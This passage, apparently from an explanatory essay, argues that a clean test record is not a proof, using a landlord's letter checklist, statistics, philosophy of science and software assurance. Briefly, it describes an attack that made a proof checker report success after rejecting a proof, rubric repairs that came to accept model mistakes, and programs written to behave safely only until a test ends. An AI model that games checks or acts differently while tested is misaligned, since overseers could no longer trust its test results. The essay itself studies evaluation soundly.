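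Each case comes with an intended answer. A "teacher" applies the full policy without seeing that answer, and the case enters the training pool only if the teacher's answer matches the intended one. The stronger model then revises the program, and the process repeats for up to eight rounds. Mazza and Levi ran the process five times with the adversaries and five times without them to test whether the adversaries helped.

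| Task | Score without adversaries | Score with adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a critic of fitness-coaching messages | 78.3% | 83.9% |
| Judging when a support agent should escalate | 81.6% | 81.5% |
| Checking an AI agent's research plan | 81.3% | 86.5% |
| Matching a request to items on a screen | 74.4% | 78.2% |

The adversaries helped on three tasks and made no difference on the fourth. Only the improvement on research plans would be statistically significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. Even on that task, more than one test case in eight still came out wrong, so the process had missed many counterexamples.

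Mazza and Levi acknowledge that correctness depends on the teacher's reading of the policy. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, serves as the teacher and both adversaries, so all three can share a misreading. Requiring agreement also discards the cases on which two readings differ, and for a word like "clear" those may be the most important ones to show a person.

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from ordinary attempts at a task, comparing several solutions to find differences that a rubric ignores. In one example, a user wants a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One solution uses formulas and another pastes in the same numbers, so only the first will update when the data change. The rubric gives both the same score, so it is missing a criterion. The landlord could have three officers write to the same tenant, then consider whether any difference between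 the letters that pass matters to R.

On a spreadsheet benchmark, rubrics from the full system passed 29.5% of 312 wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that a model wrote from the task and the original workbook. The system's first drafts did about as well before any repair, so comparing solutions was not the reason for the difference. The program that wrote those drafts had a better prompt and had access to the differences between the correct workbook and the original.

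Solutions from three different models exposed problems that a single attempt had missed, which led to repairs of 20 more rubrics. AI reviewers examined 19 of these and judged 11 better, four worse, and four neither better nor worse. Some of the worse rubrics now accepted a mistake that all three models had made. Similarly, if all three officers add the direct-debit paragraph out of habit, comparing their letters won't reveal that it is confusing.

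### What 300 clean letters show

Suppose the landlord picks 300 letters at random from those that passed the checklist, and readers find all of them clear. If the true share of unclear letters were p, the chance of 300 clear ones in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is just under 1%. For n letters, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately:

**95% upper bound on the failure rate = 3/n.**

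The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this formula to surgeons who have not seen a given complication, as long as n is above 30. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without the complication can rule out only a rate above about 5%.

The "95%" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean sample this large would turn up less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the landlord knew beforehand. The bound assumes that readers notice every unclear letter. If they notice only half, it doubles to 2%.

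If a landlord sends 20,000 letters a year, a bound of 1% means that up to 200 could be unclear. The soundness claim allows no exceptions, and no clean sample can reduce the bound to zero.

The bound is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. Suppose an old checklist is known to let through 1% of unclear letters, and a new one let through none of the 100 it was tested on. A cautious manager who treats the new checklist's 3% bound as its failure rate will keep the old one, although nothing in the record suggests that the new one is worse. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several of these bounds compounds the pessimism.

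### When the 3/n rule does not apply

The rule requires independent draws from the cases that will actually arise. Many test sets with impressive totals don't meet this requirement:

- **Hand-picked letters.** An officer who chooses 300 typical letters will leave out the odd ones, where most faults are.
- **Failed attacks.** A red team's letters may be much harder than ordinary ones, but nobody knows how the share of successful attacks relates to the share of ordinary letters that are unclear.
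- **Near-copies.** If 300 letters come from one template and differ only in name and sum, they may amount to a single test of the template.
- **Reused letters.** Running 300 stored letters ten times does not give 3,000 draws, and the checklist's author may have written it with those letters in mind.

*The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) rightly claims only "synthetic conformance" for its program, which decides whether a change to an AI agent's memory or beliefs had proper authority. The program gave the right answer on all 576 held-out test cases. Dividing 3 by 576 would give an upper bound of about 0.5% on its error rate. But the cases were computer-generated from 24 families of change, so if errors affect whole families, the number of independent draws is closer to 24 than 576. The families also weren't a random sample from real use.

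Dividing 3 by Si and Zhang's 4,278 altered edits would give a meaningless bound of 0.07%. But they also drew 300 real Scratch projects at random, and the checker accepted at least one edit in 283 of them. Running the projects before and after the edits revealed no change in behaviour, though they couldn't assess six edits because the project behaved differently on each run. If each of the 283 projects counts as one draw, the bound is about 1.1%. It covers only changes that show up in a short automatic run in which nobody plays the game.

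### Testing for very high reliability

For some systems, a failure rate of 1% is far too high. Aviation authorities expect critical aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of running a single copy continuously.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (1993) that testing a system before it enters service cannot establish ultrahigh dependability. They also gave a rule of thumb that someone who has watched a system run for some period without failing, and has no other information, should give only about even odds that it will run for as long again without failing. The same applies to letters. If every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, then after 300 letters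 without a failure, the chance that the next 300 will also have none is 301/601, or about 50%.

Littlewood and Strigini did not think other evidence, such as good development practice, the record of earlier products and formal proof, could close so large a gap. They claimed only that nobody could know in advance that they had such reliable software, not that it was impossible. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied similar arithmetic to self-driving cars in "Driving to Safety" (2016). To show with 95% confidence that the cars kill people no more often than American drivers do, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death.

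Later work, some of it by Strigini, offers a partial workaround. A system may have no relevant faults, in which case it will never fail. If an engineer is 90% sure before testing that there are no such faults, then after a clean run the chance of another clean run of the same length is at least 97%, whatever the failure rate would be if there were a fault. Without that prior confidence, the chance was 50%. In 2022, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Strigini extended this reasoning to systems that people introduce gradually, so that each period of safe use helps to justify the next.

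Testing alone can't justify the 90%, so the justification has to come from something like a proof or a thorough inspection of the design. An engineer might have such grounds for a small, well-understood program, but the landlord's manager doesn't, since the checklist has just failed on a letter about direct debits.

### What to do with a counterexample

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976). His main case is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. A cube fits the formula, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

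Mathematicians could give up the formula, restrict it to a safer class of solids, or find the step of the proof that fails for the hollow cube and make that step a condition of the theorem. The landlord has similar choices.

| Response | For the direct-debit letter | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | C6: the letter gives only one instruction about how the debt will be paid | Clear letters that offer two ways to pay will fail |
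| Narrow the scope | The claim no longer covers letters that mention direct debit | Someone has to read those letters |
| Withdraw the claim | The checklist becomes a first filter, and someone reads every letter | The landlord loses most of the time it saved |

Lakatos preferred to look for the broken step, because it shows how far the fault extends. Here, the broken step was the consultant's assumption that readable paragraphs make a readable letter. Banning this one pair of paragraphs would leave 779 other pairs, some of which may conflict in the same way, whereas C6 covers every conflict about how to pay. Castle and Rubeck similarly require each repair to state a general rule instead of copying the failed case, but the rule must be no broader than the case justifies. If another counterexample soon follows each new condition, as with the list for hearing music from a Walkman, the honest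 response is to withdraw the claim.

Lakatos also described a response he called monster-barring. Some mathematicians declared that the hollow cube was not a real polyhedron, so it could not refute a theorem about polyhedra. The manager would do the same by replying that "clear" never had anything to do with how tenants pay. That reply would change R, because the letter is unclear on the reading the consultant wrote down.

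Castle and Rubeck guard against this by setting the order of decisions. An authorised person may decide whether to repair the software or change the rule only after a reviewer has judged the case by the existing rule. A landlord can have good reasons to change R, but changing it creates a new claim with a new date, and the old claim remains refuted. Someone then also has to review the stored letters, because the right answers for some of them may have changed.

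Repairing a rubric can unintentionally bend the requirement to fit the outputs. On the tasks where solutions from three models had prompted new repairs, Hasanbeig and colleagues found that the repaired rubrics passed 61% of one model's outputs that the benchmark had marked wrong, compared with 11% without the repairs. Some of those outputs were right, and the benchmark's answer was wrong. In other cases, the repair had made the rubric accept a mistake that the models shared.

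### Old tests and repaired checklists

Before the manager wrote C6, the direct-debit letter could expose a fault in the checklist. The manager then designed C6 to reject that letter, so the new checklist will reject it whether or not other faults remain. The letter can still reveal that someone has deleted C6 by accident, but it is very unlikely to reveal any other fault.

Castle and Rubeck measured this effect in a small experiment with software that recommends cat breeds. A model had eight approved counterexamples to learn from, and the researchers withheld 21 other cases. They compared three versions of the software: one that the model had repaired step by step, one rebuilt from the written rules that came out of the repairs, and one rebuilt from the raw examples. All three passed all eight old cases, but each failed at least four of the withheld ones, with scores of 16, 17 and 14 out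 of 21. Each version had only a single run, so the differences between them may be chance.

Philipp ran into the same problem with an attack that made a proof checker report success after rejecting a proof. His first fix locked the body of every function that prints a verdict. This stopped the original attack, but an outside reviewer then got two variants past it. Philipp responded by locking each involved file in full. When his old attacks fail on a rerun, he now describes the result as evidence about those attacks only.

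Fresh random samples can also mislead if the landlord keeps repairing the checklist and resampling until a sample comes out clean. Suppose ten successive versions each let through 1% of unclear letters. Each version has about a 5% chance of a clean sample of 300, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten gets one. The landlord should therefore report how many versions failed before the one that passed.

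It also helps to hide some of the counterexamples from whoever makes the repairs. If the officers find ten, the landlord can show the manager five and use the other five to test the repaired list. Once the manager has seen the second five, they become regression tests, and the officers have to look for new counterexamples.

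## Why failure to falsify is not proof

Suppose the manager adds C6 to the checklist, the consultant signs for the new version, and the two officers spend another day trying to write a confusing letter that passes. This time they can't do it. The manager might reason as follows:

1. If the soundness claim were false, the officers would have found a counterexample.
2. They found none.
3. So the soundness claim is true.

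The argument has a valid form, modus tollens: if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P. Premise 2 is true as long as nobody dismissed an apparent counterexample by deciding afterwards that the letter was clear enough. The conclusion then depends on premise 1, which is about the officers' search as much as the checklist. When the consultant examined version 3, she also looked for a counterexample and found none, yet the soundness claim was false.

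### Severe tests

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper started from the fact that one black swan refutes "all swans are white", while no number of white swans proves it. He called a theory "corroborated" if it had survived serious attempts to refute it. He insisted that corroboration depends on the severity of the tests rather than their number, and that it is a record of past performance that does not make the theory probable. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a similar point about software around 1970, saying that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

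Only an unclear letter that meets every condition can refute the claim, so letters that staff already know to be clear don't test it, however many there are. A related puzzle in philosophy is that "all ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a white shoe seems to support it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, avoid the puzzle by accepting only ravens as evidence about ravens. That rule is a little too strict. If an officer collects 100 letters that confused tenants and finds that every one lacks some condition, the claim has survived a real test, although none of the letters met all the conditions.

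Deborah Mayo developed Popper's idea of severity in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). In her view, a result is good evidence for a claim only if the claim passed a test it would very probably have failed if it were false. This is premise 1 with "very probably" added. A landlord who finds no complaints about confusing letters has not tested the checklist severely, because confused tenants seldom complain.

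In a 2009 paper, Elliott Sober rejected the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as a general rule. If people are more likely to observe something when a hypothesis is true than when it is false, failing to observe it counts against the hypothesis, though perhaps only slightly. The empty complaints file is therefore very weak evidence that no letters are confusing, and it would be no evidence at all if confused tenants never complained.

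Sober has argued that modus tollens has no valid probabilistic version. Suppose the officers would probably have found a counterexample if the claim were false, and they found none. It does not follow that the claim is probably true, because that also depends on how probable the claim was before they searched.

### How far a clean search should move an opinion

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the decomposition is sound. Let q be the search's detection power. After a clean search, Bayes' rule gives:

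**probability of soundness = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)).**

The consultant's signature, with the likelihood ratio of 3 used earlier, raised the chance of soundness from 50% to 75%. On average, then, 75 of every 100 signed checklists are sound. The officers find no counterexample to the sound ones, assuming that nobody mistakes a clear letter for an unclear one. If q is 0.8, they miss the fault in an average of five of the 25 unsound checklists. That leaves 80 checklists with no counterexample found, of which 75, or about 94%, are sound. If q is 0.3, they miss the fault in an average of 17.5, and about 81% of the checklists with no counterexample found are sound.

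| Detection power q | Starting from 25% | Starting from 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 32% | 81% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 94% |
| 0.95 | 87% | 98% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The manager's argument is a proof only in the last row. In every other row, the result depends on how likely the checklist was to be sound before the search. If only one checklist in 100 were sound, a clean search with q at 0.95 would leave a 17% chance that this one is sound, even though the test was severe.

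Colin Howson and other Bayesians have used cases like this against Mayo, arguing that a severe test can be poor grounds for belief. Mayo replies that the share of true hypotheses in some collection is not evidence about the hypothesis being tested. Her reply has some force in the landlord's case, since nobody knows how many arrears checklists are sound, and it isn't obvious which checklists to count. In the access-control audit, only seven of the 23 restrictions that the author had transcribed faithfully were sound, but that rate may not hold for housing letters. Still, anyone deciding whether to rely on the list needs a starting probability, even a rough one, so a tester can report q and let readers supply their own p.

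### Blind spots that testers share with the signatory

The 94% figure is based on the assumption that the officers find 80% of the faults the consultant missed before signing, but they may well miss those faults too.

Suppose that of 100 unsound checklists, 80 have obvious faults and 20 have subtle ones. The officers would find every obvious fault and no subtle one, so their detection power over the whole group is 80%. The consultant signs ten of the checklists with obvious faults and all 20 with subtle faults. The officers find a fault in only ten of the 30 she signs, so q falls to a third.

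She also signs 90 of 100 sound checklists. That leaves 90 sound and 20 unsound checklists with both her signature and a clean search, so the probability that one of them is sound is 82%. A manager who treated the signature and the search as independent would calculate 94%.

The officers in the example share habits of thought with the consultant, and they also took the scope and the reading of R from her attestation. If her reading overlooks something that tenants need to know, the officers will judge their letters by the same reading and find nothing wrong.

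Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, model this problem in software. Engineers use one specification to build both a system and its test oracle, the means of judging whether a test passed. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is likely to accept the wrong behaviour. In their example, which uses invented probabilities, a wrong system passes its tests 33% of the time, or 13% if the engineers test only when they are highly confident that the specification is testable.

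The printed probabilities can't produce the 33%, because none of the pass rates for a wrong system is above 30%. They give about 14% and 8%. The published results come out exactly if one entry, printed as 30%, should be about 86%. Either way, the shared specification makes testing less effective. With the printed figures, testing catches 94% of wrong systems when the specification is right but only 70% when it is wrong. If the entry is about 86%, that 70% falls to 15%.

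Repeating a search raises the same problem. Suppose the officers have had one clean day with q at 0.8, which took the probability from 75% to 94%. If a second day has the same power and would miss faults independently of the first, another clean result raises the probability to 98.7%. If they just try the same ideas again, it stays at 94%. Bloomfield and Rushby derive the general rule. A second piece of evidence E2, after a first piece E1, multiplies belief in a claim C by:

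**P(E2 given C and E1) / P(E2 given E1).**

A sound checklist always gives a clean search, so the numerator of this fraction is 1. The denominator is the probability, judged before the second day's search, that it would also be clean. This is 95% for an independent search but 100% for a repeat, so a repeat adds no evidence. The paper concludes that someone with a record of passed tests should look for a different kind of evidence. For example, the landlord could ask debt advisers, who regularly meet confused tenants, to write the next set of letters before reading the consultant's report.

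When two kinds of evidence fail independently, one can multiply the doubt each leaves. In an example by Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automatic analysis gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. If engineers are only 90% sure that the two kinds of evidence are adequately diverse and independent, they multiply 99.5% by 90%, which lowers the confidence to about 89.5%.

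That seems too low, since testing alone gave 95% and the second analysis found nothing wrong. If the only worry is that both methods would miss the same faults, the second analysis at worst adds nothing. Averaging 99.5% and 95% with weights of 90% and 10% gives about 99%.

### When a clean search is a proof

Dijkstra's "never" has an exception when the scope is finite and a tester checks every case in it without error. The tester would then have found any counterexample, so premise 1 is certain and the conclusion follows.

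Such searches often take too long to carry out. Dijkstra's example was a machine that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ pairs at 20 microseconds each would take more than 11,000 years. The landlord has the same problem on a smaller scale. If every letter consisted of two of the 40 approved paragraphs, staff could read all 1,560 ordered pairs. With six paragraphs in a fixed order, there are 3,838,380 combinations, even before counting different names, sums and dates. Readers also make mistakes, so even a complete reading would not make premise 1 certain.

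For formally defined conditions, a program can cover every case without trying them one by one. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) did this in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* for rules that assess the security of AI projects. An assessor scores each security control, such as access restrictions or vulnerability scanning, from 0 to 3. The rules turn these scores into a level from 0 to 3 for each of 54 attack techniques, where a higher level means an easier attack.

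The three researchers wanted to show that the rules have four properties:

- Every calculated value stays on the scale from 0 to 3.
- Every combination of scores gives each technique a level.
- When several rules apply, the one with the highest level decides.
- Strengthening a control never makes an attack look easier.

They stated these properties as 302 proof obligations. For each one, they used a solver, a program that reasons about logical constraints, to search for scores that would violate the property. Each time, the solver showed that no such scores exist.

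The 15 controls that the researchers scored in real projects allow over a billion combinations, and each of the 302 queries covers every combination relevant to it. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the queries as 302 test cases and apply the 3/n rule to get an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. If the solver is correct and the queries express the properties correctly, there are no violations left to find.

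The proof covers only the step from scores to levels. Two assessors independently scored 15 controls in each of two projects. They agreed exactly on 18 of the 30 scores and differed by one level on 11. On the remaining score, for vulnerability scanning in one project, one assessor gave 0 and the other gave 2. The four properties also do not show that a technique with level 0 is hard to carry out in practice. Showing that would require a soundness claim linking the rules to real attacks.

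### Test sets that would prove correctness

A smaller set of tests can also prove a program correct if it is certain to expose any error. John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart worked out the conditions for this in their 1975 paper *Toward a theory of test data selection*. They considered criteria for choosing tests, such as "run every statement at least once", each of which many different test sets can satisfy.

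A criterion is reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it agree, so that either every set passes or every set fails. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one of these sets exposes it. If a criterion is both reliable and valid, one passed test set proves the program correct:

1. Suppose the program has an error.
2. By validity, some test set that satisfies the criterion fails.
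3. By reliability, every test set that satisfies the criterion fails.
4. But one such set passed, so the program has no error.

For the checklist in use before C6, the criterion "any ten letters that pass" is valid, because some set of ten includes the direct-debit letter, but it isn't reliable, because most sets don't. The criterion "one letter for each approved paragraph, containing only that paragraph" is reliable, because all such sets give the same result, but it isn't valid, because no letter contains two conflicting paragraphs. Goodenough and Gerhart likewise warned that running every statement of a program, or even every path through it, is not usually enough.

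The survey *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997) reports two later results that make the theorem less useful. No computable criterion can guarantee both properties for programs in general, and for any particular program, every criterion is either reliable or valid. If a criterion isn't valid, the program has an error that none of the criterion's test sets exposes. All the sets pass, and their agreement makes the criterion reliable. Establishing just one of the properties therefore achieves little.

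Together, the two properties mean that if the program is wrong, any test set chosen by this criterion will fail, which is premise 1. Someone has to prove this premise before passing the tests can prove that the program is correct, and that proof requires reasoning about all the cases the tests leave out.

Testers often bridge this gap with a uniformity assumption, which says that if one case of a certain kind works, all of them do. The landlord could assume that a letter that is clear with one balance is clear with any other, which would reduce an enormous number of letters to a manageable set. But this may be false for a tenant who has overpaid, whose letter might read "You owe −£20. Please pay it by 30 April." Uniformity is a domain assumption like A1 to A6, and passing every test won't show that it is false if all the test letters had positive balances.

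### What finite evidence can confirm

For some requirements, no method of gathering evidence can settle every case. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (November 2026), Tomás Pérez-Acle presents a theorem about a gatekeeper who decides whether to run programs that an AI system has written. The gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones, and every entry must come with finite evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle asks which rules would let both rulebooks be correct and complete.

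| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these rules, judged over a fixed number of steps (and requests) | Yes | Yes |

If a program performs a forbidden operation, running it long enough will confirm that. But no method can confirm compliance for every program that complies. The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. For any program M, we can write a second program that simulates M and performs the forbidden operation if M stops. The second program complies exactly when M never stops. If every compliant program had checkable evidence of its compliance, we could search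 for that evidence while running M. Eventually we would find the evidence or M would stop, so we could always decide whether M stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

The same argument works for leaks. Suppose a program publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0, but publishes 0 only after M stops if the secret is 1. The published reports differ exactly when M never stops, so no system of evidence can confirm every leak. A program that hasn't answered a request may just be slow, and one that has answered every request so far may fail to answer the next.

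The theorem assumes that programs are written in a language that can express any computation and run with no limit on time or memory. It also assumes that the rule concerns only behaviour an observer can see. In the secrecy example, that includes what a program publishes but not when. A time limit makes every rule in the table decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But a checker that is always right must take about as long as the limit on some programs.

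Under the theorem, it is still possible to prove some programs safe. A program whose code contains no forbidden operation will never perform one, so that condition is sound for the first rule. But the theorem rules out a checkable list of conditions that is both sound and complete. Pérez-Acle describes how to build a safe program that a given sound checker misses. The program searches for evidence that the checker certifies it, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. A sound checker can never certify this program, so the program never performs the operation and is therefore safe. When he classified every model in a family of very small machines, the condition that the code contains no forbidden operation admitted 72% of the safe ones with three states and 47% of those with five.

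The difficulty is also rare in ordinary programs. Among 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe programs in the longest group, but a 128-step test missed none in any group. Even the 128-step test would miss a program written to behave safely until the test is over, so it makes sense to ask who wrote the programs before relying on a clean record.

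The landlord's difficulty is different: the landlord lacks the time to judge every letter and has no formal definition of "clear". There are only finitely many letters of a given length, so no theorem about computation rules out judging them all.

### Whether enough testing is proof for practical purposes

An engineer may object that nobody demands certainty before crossing a bridge, and that a long enough record of clean tests is as good as a proof for any practical decision.

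Safety engineers have worked out a version of this view. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2020) takes a standard from epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Ideally, no new information could overturn a justification, but only someone who knew everything could be sure of that. In practice, the standard requires that the people responsible have dealt with every doubt and can't imagine new information that would change their evaluation. Bloomfield and Rushby say developers and assessors may stop work when they reach this point.

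Showing that a requirement is met takes much more than "enough testing", which can't by itself establish the reliability that critical aircraft systems need. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that around 10,000 hours of testing might be enough, but only if engineers are already 95% confident that the system has no critical faults and it enters service gradually. Most of the assurance comes from the evidence that justifies this prior confidence.

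The practical standard still depends on what people can imagine. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) discuss an example in which a father reads an argument that Tim, a student, is safe to drive his teenage son to a football game. The argument covers Tim's licence, accident record and testimonials, but not the condition of Tim's car. A father who didn't think of the car could honestly say that he had no doubts left. The consultant was in the same position before the officers wrote the direct-debit letter.

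In their earlier manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby write that a case loses its indefeasibility if there may be doubts that nobody knows about. By that standard, no real case would qualify, because there may always be such doubts. Their method makes the practical standard harder to meet by accident, because developers have to search for objections, record each one and how they answered it, and explicitly accept any that remain. The record at least lets a reader see which objections the developers considered. Developers must also consider how small doubts add up, since ten minor warnings may be tolerable when a hundred are not. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the existing categories of doubt may be incomplete for advanced AI, and propose adding doubts about outside conditions that the developer can't control.

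The engineer is right that people can act without certainty. A landlord who is 94% sure of the checklist may reasonably use it, especially since an unsound list can still produce mostly clear letters. But calling this "proof" encourages people to use the result where it doesn't apply. A proof covers every case within its stated assumptions, including unusual ones, while a test record supports a forecast about cases like the ones tested. That forecast may be of little use to the landlord once staff start combining paragraphs in new ways or trying to get letters past the checks. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that indefeasible assurance is not certainty.

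### Whether an unrefuted claim has no support

Testing can never prove a claim, but a checklist that has survived a month of attacks is more credible than one written this morning. Some people overlook this and conclude that a clean record is worthless.

This is wrong because, under the formula, a clean result from any search with some detection power raises the probability of soundness, unless p is already 0 or 1. Dijkstra's remark is about proving that bugs are absent, and a result can be good evidence without proving that. An unrefuted claim may have withstood a month of skilled attacks, or nobody may have examined it. In the second case q is 0, and the critic is right that the lack of a refutation provides no support.

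Popper's position comes close to the critic's, since he denied that corroboration makes a theory more probable. He argued that a universal law about an infinite universe has probability zero, and a search that finds no counterexample can't raise a probability that starts at zero. Wesley Salmon objected that if corroboration isn't evidence about the future, we have no reason to rely on a well-tested theory rather than an untested one when we make predictions. Salmon's objection is hard to answer for anyone who has to choose between two checklists. Popper's argument also doesn't apply to the landlord's claim, which covers a finite number of letters and could easily be true.

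Some safety engineers have tried to measure how much support a claim gains by surviving doubts, without assigning probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method by Goodenough and colleagues, named after Francis Bacon, who recommended establishing theories by eliminating the reasons they might be false. Engineers list the doubts about a claim and count how many they have resolved, so a claim with 16 of 20 doubts resolved scores 16|20. Each doubt resolved raises confidence, but the method doesn't specify by how much. This avoids invented probabilities, but the count doesn't show whether the four remaining doubts are serious, and a landlord could reach 20|20 by listing only trivial doubts, such as 20 about the letterhead.
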